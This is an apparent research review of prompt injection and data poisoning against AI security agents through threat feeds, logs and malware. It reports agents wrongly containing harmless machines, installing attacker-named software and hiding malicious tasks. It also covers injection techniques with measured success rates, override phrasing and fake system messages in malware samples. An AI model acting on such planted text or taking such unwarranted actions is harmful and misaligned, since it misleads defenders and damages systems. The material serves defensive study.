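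If the attacker had typed a sentence instead, and the log had kept it, an honest administrator's computer would have published that sentence automatically. The attacker wouldn't need an AbuseIPDB account. Attacking more machines would produce more copies, each from a different, genuine reporter. AbuseIPDB merges reports that have the same comment and categories within 24 hours, but log lines usually contain a time and a machine name, so the comments would differ. Nobody seems to have published an end-to-end test of this route.

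Some software copies less attacker-supplied text into its reports. A WordPress plugin that reports login attacks used to include the username and the site's address in its public comments. After a user asked for control over this, the developer removed both from the default comment in version 1.0.4. The developer described the change as a privacy measure, but it also stopped attackers from using the username to put text in the default comment.

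Much of what an attacker writes is evidence, so removing all of it isn't a general solution. AbuseIPDB recommends that reports include the payload (the data the attacker sent) because other administrators can use it to recognise the same attack. In a security investigation, the agent may have to analyse the hostile text itself. *Poisoning the Watchtower* treats this as the main difference from injection through documents or web pages, where the hostile text is usually irrelevant to the task.

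A more practical approach is to track who supplied each field. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which concerns logs from cloud services, proposes separating the fields that the provider generates from those that the client supplies. In an AbuseIPDB record, the site calculates the score and counts the reporters, while a reporter supplies the comment, which may contain words typed by the attacker. The example server's single grade for AbuseIPDB doesn't separate these contributors.

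### Attackers can trigger the lookup

OffSeq's entry describes web campaigns in which attackers manipulated search rankings to attract agents to their pages. With a feed, attackers can trigger the lookup of an address by using it.

Some systems look up addresses automatically. *An LLM-Powered AI Agent Framework for Holistic IoT Traffic Interpretation* (2025) describes one that picks out the public IP addresses in its report on network traffic and queries VirusTotal and Shodan about them. It stores the results for later searches to retrieve, so text fetched in one investigation could reappear in another. Park (2026), in *Threat intelligence enrichment agent*, shows developers how to use Anthropic's Claude to build an agent that takes raw indicators and queries several sources by itself.

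The criminal who controls 192.0.2.102 could first describe the address in a feed and then use it to try passwords on the target's server. The criminal would choose the text, the target and roughly when the text is delivered. On a public platform, the criminal could also look up the address before trying the passwords, to check that the text had appeared.

This has a drawback for the attacker, because attacks lead to honest reports, which raise the address's confidence score and put contrary evidence next to the planted text. Addresses with little history are therefore more worrying, because a planted description may be the only one the agent finds. A tool server could help by showing the agent how many people have reported an address and how recently, but not what they wrote.

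### Text that waits for a lookup

*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) includes feeds in its threat model and describes two routes of attack. An attacker can submit a malicious address to a public feed with an injection in the description. An attacker can also compromise the provider, or intercept a poorly secured connection to it, and change the data it sends.

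An attacker can easily submit a description, but the text has to fit the platform's fields and pass any review. Compromising a provider is much harder, but it lets the attacker bypass the submission rules and edit fields that outsiders normally can't. For example, the public can't edit a short government description, but an attacker who has taken over the system that publishes it can.

Either way, the planted text sits in the outside database and does nothing until an event in the victim's network prompts a lookup. The monitoring system then adds the text to an alert for the model to read. Gazani and colleagues call this "Retrieval-Dependent Persistence". It is hard to detect in advance because there is no malicious text on the victim's machines until the lookup. Their example begins with a harmless internal event, but an attacker who can trigger lookups doesn't have to wait for one.

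How long planted text stays available depends on the platform. AbuseIPDB returns reports from the past 30 days by default and from the past 365 at most. Since May 2025, ThreatFox has excluded entries older than six months from its API, although people can still find them on the website. Copies may outlast the originals, so the secfeed server, for example, could return a planted passage after the original publisher had deleted it.

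Gazani and colleagues tested injections only in logs, not in feeds. They put 20 into simulated security alerts and, in a separate trial, one into the username of a failed login. In their threat model, the attacker can embed whatever text the attack needs, so the study doesn't show how much of that text a real platform would accept. The platforms' documentation shows that several feeds have room for an injection, but that is much weaker evidence than a measured success rate.

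### Whether it has happened

There seems to be no publicly documented case of a real attacker delivering an injection through a threat-intelligence feed, but attackers do use injections elsewhere. In March, Unit 42 (2026), Palo Alto Networks' research team, reported real examples on web pages. Zscaler found others on malicious sites posing as legitimate services. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found them in emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and any AI assistant. Some malware also contains text addressed to AI analysts.

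The lack of reported cases in feeds is only weak evidence that none exist. Google has searched the public web for known injection patterns, but nobody seems to have published a comparable search of feed comments and descriptions. AbuseIPDB would be a good place to start, since a free account allows 1,000 lookups a day and the comments are available on request.

Injections in phishing emails could also reach feeds, because security teams turn these emails into threat intelligence. For example, OTX's tool for creating pulses accepts emails as a source. It extracts the indicators, but the member writes the description, so an injection in the email would reach the pulse only if the member copied the wording or used a language model that did.

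## What injected text does to a security agent

If an agent's model follows the criminal's comment on 192.0.2.102, the damage depends on what the comment asks for and what the agent can do. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster for the security conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026, lists four things an attacker can get this way. The table applies them to the comment.

| Outcome | What the comment might lead to | What the agent needs | What the team might notice |
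|---|---|---|---|
| The agent calls a real attack harmless | A report that the address belongs to a research scanner | Only the ability to answer | Probably nothing |
| The agent sends analysts after a decoy | A report that blames an innocent machine | Only the ability to answer | The machine turns out to be clean |
| The agent stops its analysis | A refusal, or a report of a technical fault | Only the ability to answer | An unfinished case |
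| The agent misuses its own tools | A firewall rule that blocks the company's mail server | Tools that change something | A log entry, and perhaps an outage |

Seymour, who works at Salesforce, catalogued which attacker-written fields make it into a production monitoring system, then tested whether text in each field reached and steered the agents that read it. The abstract gives no results, and none seem to be public. Results from a production system would be useful because nearly all the published measurements come from simulated logs or laboratory set-ups.

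### Calling a real attack harmless

An attacker who wants an alert closed doesn't need the agent to send anything back, so McHugh lists the manipulation of AI analysts among the attacks that can work without a return channel. Data theft, by contrast, requires getting the data out, which gives defenders a second chance to stop it. The attack also works on an agent without tools, because people and programs act on its written verdict. If the agent reports that an address is a known scanner, an analyst closes the alert by hand or a program closes it automatically. Giving the agent read-only access protects the team from misused tools but doesn't prevent this attack.

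False alarms tend to get corrected because someone investigates and finds nothing, but a wrongly closed alert leaves the queue and looks like all the harmless alerts the agent closed that day. In *The Weight of Evidence*, another DEF CON 34 poster, Wilson describes altering exactly one piece of evidence per trial for a test agent that sorts alerts. Changing a single field could change the verdict, and the agent's reasoning stayed coherent, so the failure "reads exactly like good work". Wilson advises teams to monitor silent closures before they worry about noisy escalations. The abstract does not include success rates.

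Agents also wrongly close alerts about real attacks when no text has been injected. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the network of a very large technology company and let Google's Gemini 4 decide which alerts analysts should see. Without injected text, the model closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of a real attack. Some attacks had raised several alerts, but 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier software had detected were left with no open alerts. A wrongly closed alert is therefore not proof that someone injected text into it. For the same reason, an experiment that counts wrong verdicts after an injection should also count them on the same records without it.

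### Forty-eight tests on attacker-written logs

The most detailed published test of injection against an AI analyst is *Poisoning the Watchtower*, by Rohan Pandey and Archit Bhujang, from May 2026. They tested only gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. A program generated the logs, copying the field names and attack scenarios of two public research datasets. Each test used 200 logs, of which 120 recorded attacks such as SQL injection, password guessing or commands hidden in web requests. Pandey and Bhujang added an injection to each malicious log, in one field chosen at random from those an attacker could have written.

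They compared four kinds of injection:

- A plain override tells the model to ignore its instructions and call the log harmless.
- A false claim of authority poses as a note from the security team saying that somebody has already approved the entry.
- Forged structure imitates the end of the log and follows it with what looks like a finished verdict.
- Fake encoding puts a prefix in front of a plain override to make it look like encoded data.

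The model had to label a log, summarise it and recommend a response. It did each of these three tasks with no defence and with each of three defences. The first put tags around each field and added a warning to the operator's instructions that field contents were untrusted. The second also used a filter that replaced suspicious phrases before the model saw them. The third kept the tags, dropped the filter and forced the model's output into one of a few fixed labels or sentences. Four kinds of injection, three tasks and four levels of defence make 48 conditions.

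For labels, an injection counted as a success if the agent chose "benign". For summaries, it counted if the agent accepted the planted instruction, left out the attack or ended with a verdict of harmless. For advice, it counted if the agent recommended doing nothing or argued against escalating the case.

| Task | Injection | No defence | Tags | Tags and filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
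| Label | Plain override | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | Plain override | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice | Plain override | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Advice | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
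| Advice | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| All tasks | Average of all four kinds | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

The table leaves out fake encoding, which failed in every condition. That result is weak evidence about text that really is encoded, because the instruction was still in plain English after its prefix.

Plain overrides never produced a "benign" label, probably because developers have trained models against such stock phrases. This result also suggests that gpt-4o-mini could recognise these attacks when the injected text had no effect, so the planted text probably caused the 68% rate of "benign" labels under false authority (82 of 120 logs). The evidence is indirect because the published tables include no run without an injection, and the stock phrases may themselves have made the model more likely to treat a log as suspicious.

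False authority's success rate fell to 15% once the fields had tags, but rose to 33% when the researchers also limited the model to a fixed set of answers. The margin of error is about seven to nine percentage points either way, so the rise is unlikely to be chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a binary choice makes the model more likely to answer "benign" when it has already read the false claim. But elsewhere they list three permitted labels, including "suspicious", so the explanation doesn't quite fit.

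The averages in the bottom row give equal weight to all four kinds of injection, including the one that never worked, but a real attacker would use whatever works best. The average success rate of the best injection for each of the three tasks is 68% with no defence, 43% with tags, 26% with tags and the filter, and 30% with tags and fixed answers. The defences still help a great deal on this measure, but the fixed answers no longer beat the filter, and about one attempt in four still succeeds against tags and the filter. Nobody tested the filter and the fixed answers together.

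### Why summaries did worst

A model labelling a log has to pick only one word, and an obvious attack signature points strongly to one answer. A model summarising the log also has to decide which facts to include and how much doubt to express, and planted text can influence both choices. If the log appears to end with a verdict, the model can repeat it and still produce a short, fluent summary. In Pandey and Bhujang's example, the model summarised a log containing an unmistakable SQL injection attack as routine application traffic.

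Part of the difference between summaries and labels comes from the scoring, which counted a summary as a failure for omission or soft wording, but a label only if it was "benign". At least for forged structure, the gap seems too large for scoring alone to explain, since the attack succeeded in 96% of undefended summaries and 17% of undefended labels.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* also reports that forged structure led to no explicit "benign" verdicts in summaries. Pandey and Bhujang conclude that a monitoring program that looks only for such verdicts would miss nearly all the successful attacks. However, the summary in their own example says that the log "has been classified as benign". The scoring program may have looked for a separate label and ignored the prose. Either way, a program that searches for suspicious words would miss a summary that simply leaves out the attack.

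This matters for threat intelligence because most analysts want a summary from a lookup. An agent that returned only a label would be harder to fool but would give the analyst much less information.

### How far the results apply to other models

The figures come from one old, small model reading synthetic logs. Real logs contain truncated fields and formatting quirks that could break an injection or help it. The attacker in the experiment had one attempt per log and never saw the model's answer, and the model had no tools. A patient attacker facing a real agent might therefore do better.

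Pandey and Bhujang unintentionally show how quickly such figures go out of date. They built a simulated analyst that used no language model and based its behaviour on earlier research on prompt injection. The simulation predicted that plain overrides would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended labelling task, but the rate against gpt-4o-mini was zero. There is no reason to expect the 68% and 96% figures to stay accurate for much longer.

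Two studies found that crude injected instructions have little effect on newer models. In Canale's simulation, fixed instruction-like strings in attacker-written fields caused Gemini 4 to close no additional cases and a smaller Gemini model to close one more. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) put explicit override instructions into 35 malicious programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had identified correctly, and the model still called none of them benign. False but plausible explanations worked better in both studies, and the next section covers them under data poisoning.

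The wording of the analyst's request can matter as much as the model. Nakajima (2026), in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia conference, tested a forensic agent that used MCP to control Velociraptor, which collects evidence from computers and can run commands on them. Nakajima assumed that an attacker had already broken into a Windows machine and created a scheduled task there. The task's settings contained text that imitated the end of the tool result and then claimed to come from a security administrator, combining the two kinds of injection that worked best on gpt-4o-mini. The text told the agent to report that it had found no threat.

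Nakajima ran four models 50 times with each of four requests, ranging from a formal specification to a casual question. The table shows how often the agent hid the malicious task.

| Request | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step, with a fixed JSON answer | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 10% | 44% | 34% | 100% |
| Brief review | 34% | 72% | 96% | 100% |
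| Casual question | 0% | 88% | 74% | 98% |

(JSON is a common text format for data with named fields.) Nakajima credits the fixed format, which leaves the model no room to change its output or switch tasks. But the formal request also spelled out the steps and told the model what kinds of suspicious signs to look for. The planted text demanded a sentence that did not fit the required format, so an attacker who adapted to the format might do better. Fixed answers worked less well in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, where attacks that claimed false authority still succeeded in a third of cases.

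Requiring a structured answer still looks like an easy improvement. But analysts in a hurry write casual questions, and with those, injections succeeded at least 74% of the time on three of these four models. An operator could avoid relying on the analyst's wording by building the structured request into the agent.

Nakajima also demonstrated a route similar to a feed lookup. The attacker put the text in a web server's response header. When the agent looked up a suspicious connection, the header came back with the other enrichment data, and the agent suppressed the finding. The talk gives no success rate for this route, but it shows that enrichment alone can carry text from an attacker's server into an agent's context.

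### Sending analysts after a decoy

With different planted text, Nakajima's agent reported a legitimate updater for Microsoft's Edge browser as suspicious and made up reasons. An analyst who trusts the report might waste time removing a harmless program and close the case while the attacker's scheduled task is still running.

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested whether text injected into web logs could make a model misdirect an analyst. The researchers planted an instruction in the part of a web request that identifies the visitor's browser, then had five small open models summarise the logs. The attack succeeded if the summary told the analyst to report the incident to the attacker's email address. An analyst who obeyed would send the attacker details of the investigation.

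The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs, or 16.1%, but the rate varied widely. With one poisoned log among ten, it succeeded 60.4% of the time. With 50 logs it never succeeded, although the poisoned log reached the model in every run. With 100, the search step that picks out relevant logs never retrieved the poisoned one, so the model didn't see it. Repeating the poisoned log in a batch of ten cut the success rate to 13.6%, perhaps because the repetition made it look like noise.

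The fall from 60.4% to zero is a poor guide to how a current model would behave, because small models from 2024 may lose track of a planted sentence in a long text for reasons that don't apply to stronger models. A lookup of one address also usually returns only a handful of records, which is much closer to the ten-log case. Analysts narrow their searches to the most relevant records too, and an attacker can make a record look relevant by mentioning the kind of attack the analysts are looking for.

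### Malware that addresses AI analysts

Malware authors have begun writing text for the models that examine their programs. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the first publicly documented example, a Windows program its author named Skynet. Someone in the Netherlands uploaded it anonymously to VirusTotal in early June 2025. The program set up a connection through Tor and collected information about the victim's computer, but it looked unfinished. For example, it only printed that information to the screen.

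Skynet contained text instructing any model that read the code to forget its previous instructions, act as a calculator and reply that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tested it on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued their analysis. The researchers could only guess at the malware author's motives, which may have been just curiosity.

A more elaborate sample with a different aim appeared a year later. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program that lets an attacker control a Mac remotely and steal browser data and stored passwords. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, links it with high confidence to a group of North Korea-aligned hacking campaigns. When the analysis came out in June, none of the conventional scanners on VirusTotal that examine a file without running it detected the sample.

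Gaslight contains 38 fake system messages, totaling about 3.5 kilobytes. Some say that the session has expired, that memory or disk space has run out, or that operations keep failing. Others warn of injection vulnerabilities in the material. The messages are placed among markers that imitate those a host uses to separate its own instructions from the file being examined. A model that mistakes them for real host messages may respond as if its session had broken down and abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

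SentinelLABS does not report testing whether this works on any model. The design avoids the weakness that made Skynet fail, because a model can act on a fake error message without classifying the malware as harmless. The false warnings about injection may work better on models trained to stop when they detect signs of an attack. SentinelLABS also mentions that leaked code from the Shai-Hulud malware contained a string intended to stop Anthropic's Claude Code from analysing it.

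The harm from an aborted analysis depends on how the operator has set up the agent. If the unfinished case goes to a human, the attacker has used up some of the team's time but also drawn attention to the file. If the software records "no findings" when the agent fails, the result is the same as calling the malware harmless. Operators can prevent this by treating every aborted analysis as suspicious, but an attacker could then flood the analysts with aborted cases.

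Neither sample used a threat-intelligence feed to deliver its text. The example server returns VirusTotal's verdicts on a file, not the text inside it, so an agent that looked up Gaslight's hash there would not see the 38 messages. But articles about malware can include the injected text, and Check Point Research printed Skynet's in full.

### Misusing the agent's tools

In the most serious of Nakajima's demonstrations, injected text made the agent misuse Velociraptor, which can run commands on every computer it monitors. Nakajima got the agent to open a remote connection for the attacker, move from a Windows machine to a Linux one and send data out. The agent was more likely to recognise an injection when it was told outright to run a malicious program. The attack worked better when the agent was led to open a file as part of its investigation and the file contained the next instruction,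 because the agent then found that instruction in a result it had requested itself.

Nakajima gives no success rates for these attacks. A restricted Velociraptor role, which lets the agent collect evidence but not run arbitrary commands, prevented them. It didn't stop the agent from hiding the malicious task or blaming the browser updater.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. Their attacker had no account on the target and sent it faulty web requests, because well-run software records its errors. In one example, the attacker sent a social network a request to follow a user whose "name" was a false explanation of a fault and a recommended repair. The application logged that no such user existed and copied the whole name into the log. A flood of other failed requests set off an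 alert, which started the agent.

The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, read the system's measurements first and reached the poisoned log at its fifth step. It accepted the log's explanation and chose the recommended repair, installing software from a source the attacker had named. The agent didn't question the repair advice, though there was no good reason for it to be in an error log. It also added the exact version number of the company's web server, which the attacker hadn't supplied. That detail made the false diagnosis more convincing to any human who had to approve it.

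Ordinary injections mostly failed against these agents, which tended to flag them as suspicious. The planted repair succeeded because it offered the agent an easy way to finish the task its operator had set. A comment in a threat-intelligence feed could do the same by recommending a "fix" for an infection, and readers of such feeds expect advice.

Researchers at the company Tenet demonstrated a similar attack on commercial products at DEF CON 34. According to SC Media, their technique, GhostJacking, worked on agents connected through MCP to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry. For Cloudflare, the attacker sends a web request that the firewall will block and hides an instruction in it, disguised as security scanner output. Cloudflare logs the request. When a user later asks the agent to review and fix errors, the agent reads the instruction and may make harmful changes or run malware.

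The example server's tools mostly look things up, so an attacker would have little to misuse. The danger comes from other tools the host has connected to the same agent, such as one that changes firewall rules.

### Containing machines that nobody attacked

An agent with containment tools can do damage by using them too readily. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) simulates an incident in which an attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches sensitive data and tries to exfiltrate it. The agent has 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts. It can cut a machine off from the network, block a domain or reset a user's account. Barnes scores only the agent's actions, not what it writes in its report.

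*Frontier Security Agents Lack Restraint* (Barnes, 2026) tests eight models on 40 incidents each. The wrong containment column gives the share of incidents in which the agent took at least one containment action against a harmless target. The last column gives the share in which the agent used a detail, such as a domain name, that appeared only in planted text. That column covers injections that imitated normal security material, such as fake advisories and log entries.

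| Model | Any containment | Wrong containment | Average step of first containment | Used details from realistic injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 7.8 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 9.8 | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 4.3 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 15% |
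| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 25% |

Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but all often acted against something harmless as well. Crude overrides succeeded in at most 7.5% of incidents, which fits the log experiments, while realistic injections succeeded much more often. The newer Claude models were more prone to both problems than Sonnet 4.5, so a team can't assume that an upgrade will make its agent more careful.

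The experiment can't show whether the injections provoked the needless containment, because Barnes put injections in every incident, leaving no clean incidents for comparison. Barnes also describes resistance to injection as separate from restraint. GPT-5.2 used details from planted text of any kind in at most about a third of incidents, yet it contained something harmless in 82.5%. So in roughly half the incidents, it took a wrong action without copying anything from an injection, although planted text could still have made it more alarmed in general.

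Barnes attributes much of GPT-5.2's behaviour to habits from training. The model regularly isolated the second machine in the attack path and blocked harmless billing and personnel websites, often without first looking for evidence about them. A feed entry that made an innocent address look slightly suspicious might be enough to make such an agent block it, even if the entry contained no instructions.

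The test conditions may have made the models look worse than they are. The instructions listed every containment tool with example calls, which could have encouraged the agents to use them. The settings published with the OpenSec (2026) leaderboard show that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 ran without reasoning before they acted. The sample of 40 incidents per model is also small, and there are no results from human analysts on the same incidents.

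An agent that holds back from containment can also let an attack proceed. Sonnet 4.5 tied for the fewest wrong containments, but it took no containment action in 15 of its 40 incidents. In each of those 15, it investigated for 11 to 15 steps and then filed a report, and the attacker got as far as trying to exfiltrate the data.

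## False reports that contain no instruction

The criminal who controls 192.0.2.102 could mislead the agent without giving it an order, for example by stating in the comment that the address belongs to a university's research scanner. An agent that relies on this claim will tell the analyst the address is harmless, or will close the alert if its operator has told it to close harmless ones. This is data poisoning, which means planting false statements in a source so that its readers draw wrong conclusions. The technique predates language models and also works on human readers.

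Unlike an injection, a false report can lead a model to the wrong verdict even when the model treats the text as information, as its developers intended. Training models to ignore instructions in tool results therefore gives little protection against false reports, which may be why plausible falsehoods worked better than crude commands in Canale's simulation and the ALIBI tests.

### What an instruction filter leaves behind

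Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *AuthRank*, a study from the University of Texas at Austin, give an example. An attacker sets up a domain with a name that suggests Windows updates, for use in a future malware campaign. Before the campaign starts, the attacker publishes a blog post about an "investigation" of the domain, supposedly by an executive at a security company. The researchers wrote the post themselves, and it makes four points:

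- The domain is harmless, and a legitimate browser extension uses it to check for updates.
- None of 98 security products on VirusTotal flags it.
- The investigators found no odd behaviour and no link to known attackers.
- Security teams should "suppress alerts for this domain" unless new anomalies appear.

The last point is an instruction, but honest companies give the same advice about false alarms. If the agent mutes the alerts because it is following that instruction, the sentence has worked as an injection. The agent might instead believe the other three points, conclude that the domain is harmless and mute the alerts under a standing rule from its own operator. The log would show the same tool call in both cases.

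A perfect instruction filter would remove the advice and leave the three claims. A model with no extra defences classified the domain as benign after reading the post, and its stated reasons were the three claims, not the advice. The post would probably have worked just as well without the advice, though models' explanations of their own answers aren't always accurate, and Jia and colleagues report no run that omitted it. An attacker could also reword the advice as a claim that alerts about the domain are false alarms, leaving no instruction to filter.

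The claim that no security products flag the domain could be true. Products rarely flag a domain before an attacker uses it, so a count of zero is normal both for a harmless domain and for one being held in reserve for an attack. Confirming the count would therefore not help a fact-checker find the lie.

### Recognising fakes by their wording

Fake threat reports are easy to produce. *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021) showed how to generate them automatically and warned that they could poison defence systems that take in public reports. Later work by Huang and colleagues, cited by Jia and colleagues, concluded that people can't tell generated threat reports from real ones, whatever their background. Software hasn't done much better. The survey *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023) covers an early system that sorted posts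 into credible and non-credible and was right 71.7% of the time.

Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, attacked the classifiers that decide which texts enter a threat-intelligence system. They started with 11,074 real tweets about security. For each tweet, a small model picked out the three words that most marked it as a security message. GPT-4o kept those words and rewrote the text around them so that it had nothing to do with security. In one example, a "Remote Code Execution" vulnerability with a severity of 10 out of 10 becomes a "Remote Configuration Expansion" module with a performance rating of 10 out of 10. Three analysts removed 1,340 fakes that didn't look like security messages.

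A specialised classifier accepted 97% of the fakes as security-related. GPT-4o, which had written them, accepted 75%, and GPT-5-mini accepted 68%. Results were similar for fakes based on extracts from longer threat reports.

The classifiers had to decide whether a text was about security, not whether it was true, so the 97% figure doesn't measure how often a model would accept a false threat report as true. The blog post about the update domain is about security, so a classifier that let it through would be classifying it correctly. The experiment does show that these classifiers rely heavily on vocabulary and format, which an attacker can easily copy.

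Accepted fakes can do further damage if the team retrains its classifier on them. Shafee and colleagues added 9,402 fakes, labelled as genuine security texts, to the training data over seven rounds. The F1 score, which falls when the classifier misses real security texts or accepts irrelevant ones, dropped from 0.93 to 0.57. The score was still above 0.90 after 4,500 fakes, so an attacker would need to get thousands past the analysts who confirm the training examples. The analysts in the study knew the texts were fake and judged only whether they looked right, so analysts who checked the facts might have stopped many more.

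### Scoring the source instead

Jia and colleagues judge a document by how much the rest of the collection supports it, rather than by its content. Their method, AuthRank, adapts PageRank, the algorithm Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Threat reports seldom link to one another, and a report may cite an older one only to refute it, so AuthRank infers its own citations. It takes pairs of documents with similar text and has a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how far the later document continues the earlier one. The rating becomes the weight of a citation from the later document to the earlier one.

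The basic score of document i is

α(i) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ / Σₖ wⱼₖ] × α(j)

Here n is the number of documents, β is 0.85 and wⱼᵢ is the weight of the citation from document j to document i. The outer sum covers every document that cites i, and the inner sum covers every document that j cites. Each document passes on 85% of its score, shared among the documents it cites. In a collection of 300, a document that no other document cites gets a score of 0.15/300, or 0.0005. If a document with a score of 0.02 cites only that document, its score rises to 0.0175.

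AuthRank then adjusts scores for age. Older documents have had more time to collect citations, so after a set period a document loses 1% of its score per month and reaches zero 100 months later. A new document has had no time to collect any, so AuthRank adds the average score of its author's earlier documents. Finally, it rescales the totals so that the lowest in the collection is 0 and the highest is 1.

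To answer a question, the system first retrieves the passages most similar to it, twice as many as it needs. It then reorders them by AuthRank and keeps the top half. The model receives these passages, their scores, and an instruction to take the scores into account.

In the blog-post example, this changed the answer from "benign" to "unknown".

| | Without AuthRank | With AuthRank |
|---|---|---|
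| Top document | The attacker's post | A legitimate document |
| Similarity to the question | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| AuthRank score | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Answer | Benign | Unknown |

"Unknown" was the right answer, because no reliable source had written about the domain. But an honest post by an equally obscure author would have got the same low score, so AuthRank hadn't detected a lie. The answer protects the team only if somebody investigates unknown domains. If the team's software closes every alert that lacks evidence of harm, the attacker still gets what they wanted.

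### How strong the evidence for AuthRank is

The largest test used MS MARCO, a public set of questions and documents that isn't about security. For each question, the researchers added one to five false documents to the collection. AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The dataset has no dates or authors, so the test covered only the citation part of the method.

The security tests were much smaller, with about 300 excerpts from threat reports, news and reference articles. Apart from the blog post, they included five questions about well-known hacking groups, each with ten false passages. One set of passages linked the Russian group Cozy Bear to China. The model answered four questions correctly. For the fifth, it retrieved only false passages and declined to answer. Jia and colleagues don't report how the model answered these five questions without AuthRank, and a model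 might well know from its training that Cozy Bear is Russian.

Similar methods have had mixed results. *ClaimTrust* (Qian, Li and Wang, 2025) scored 814 political news articles by whether other articles supported or contradicted their claims. A language model rated the resulting answers 11.2% higher on average, but the share that contained the expected answer stayed at 1.5%. In *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), prompting the model to use the trust scores raised the share of exactly correct answers from 41% to 46%, but only after the system had used feedback to improve the scores. A crude score may therefore help a model little, which is a reason for caution about the letter grades in the example server.

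Jia and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the scoring. An attacker who did could publish extra posts to support the first. By the formula above, ten otherwise worthless posts that cited only the attacker's main post would multiply its basic score by more than nine, from 0.0005 to 0.00475. The security tests provide some evidence that this could work. The lone blog post scored 0.05, while the highest-scoring passage in each set of ten false ones scored between 0.22 and 0.33, higher than the legitimate document that had displaced the blog post. The passages may have supported one another, but they also contained true statements that could have linked them to legitimate documents. An attacker could also forge a respected author's name. Jia and colleagues suggest starting from a small group of verified authors, or requiring several authors to agree.

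The most serious drawback is that AuthRank can suppress genuine first reports, which have no support yet because they are new. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but didn't measure how often it happens. Results from *TIBlender* (2026), a system that collects threat reports from social media, give some idea of what a team could lose. Over 31 days, it found 1,126 indicators and vulnerabilities that also appeared in at least one of six public feeds, and 18.7% of them appeared on social media first.

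A team could reduce this drawback by treating warnings and reassurances differently. An unsupported warning from an unknown author can justify a closer look at a domain, though not an automatic block, but the team shouldn't close an alert because of an unsupported reassurance.

### When several feeds agree

Checking a claim against other sources is the obvious defence, and it works well if the sources are independent. Suppose each of three feeds has a 5% chance of being wrong about an address. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, if their errors are independent, but 1 in 20 if two of the feeds copy the third.

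Other feeds can show that a report is false if the address has already been used in attacks. In the made-up lookup of 192.0.2.102, forty reports on AbuseIPDB contradicted the idea that the address was harmless. A new domain may have no such record. Most feeds list only dangerous things, so the domain could be absent from ten of them whether a report calling it safe is true or false.

Even dangerous indicators often lack a second source. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues) compared 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes, mostly using data from December 2017 to July 2018. A few feeds overlapped significantly, but most didn't, and most indicators appeared in only one feed. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading commercial vendors that charge customers hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. For 22 hacking groups that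 both claimed to track, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds. When an indicator did appear in both, one vendor listed it about a month after the other, on average.

These measurements are old, but *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) still relies on the 2.5–4.0% figure. If that figure is still roughly right, a rule that accepted an indicator only when both vendors listed it would discard at least 96% of their data on those groups and usually accept the rest weeks late. An agent therefore can't treat the lack of a second report as a sign that the first is false.

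When feeds do agree, one publisher may have copied another. According to Dark Reading's *Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds*, a few of the open feeds in Bouwman's study overlapped significantly with other open sources, while the commercial vendors had less than 1% overlap with any open feed. Bouwman and colleagues had picked three of their four open feeds (blocklist.de, CINSscore and Emerging Threats) because other open sources reused them so much. The example server draws on all three. If another open list contains the same address as one of these feeds, that may not be independent confirmation.

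Readers often can't tell whether several reports come from the same source. Li and colleagues point out that services which combine data from many contributors can lose the record of who collected it and how. Written reports can also obscure a claim's origin. Shafee and colleagues describe how criminals claim to have stolen a company's data, and how news outlets and feeds repeat the claim before anyone verifies it. They cite Europcar, which in January 2024 denied a breach affecting 50 million users and said the data was fake. An agent that found such a claim in a news item, a feed and a vendor's summary could easily count three sources when all three were repeating one criminal's claim.

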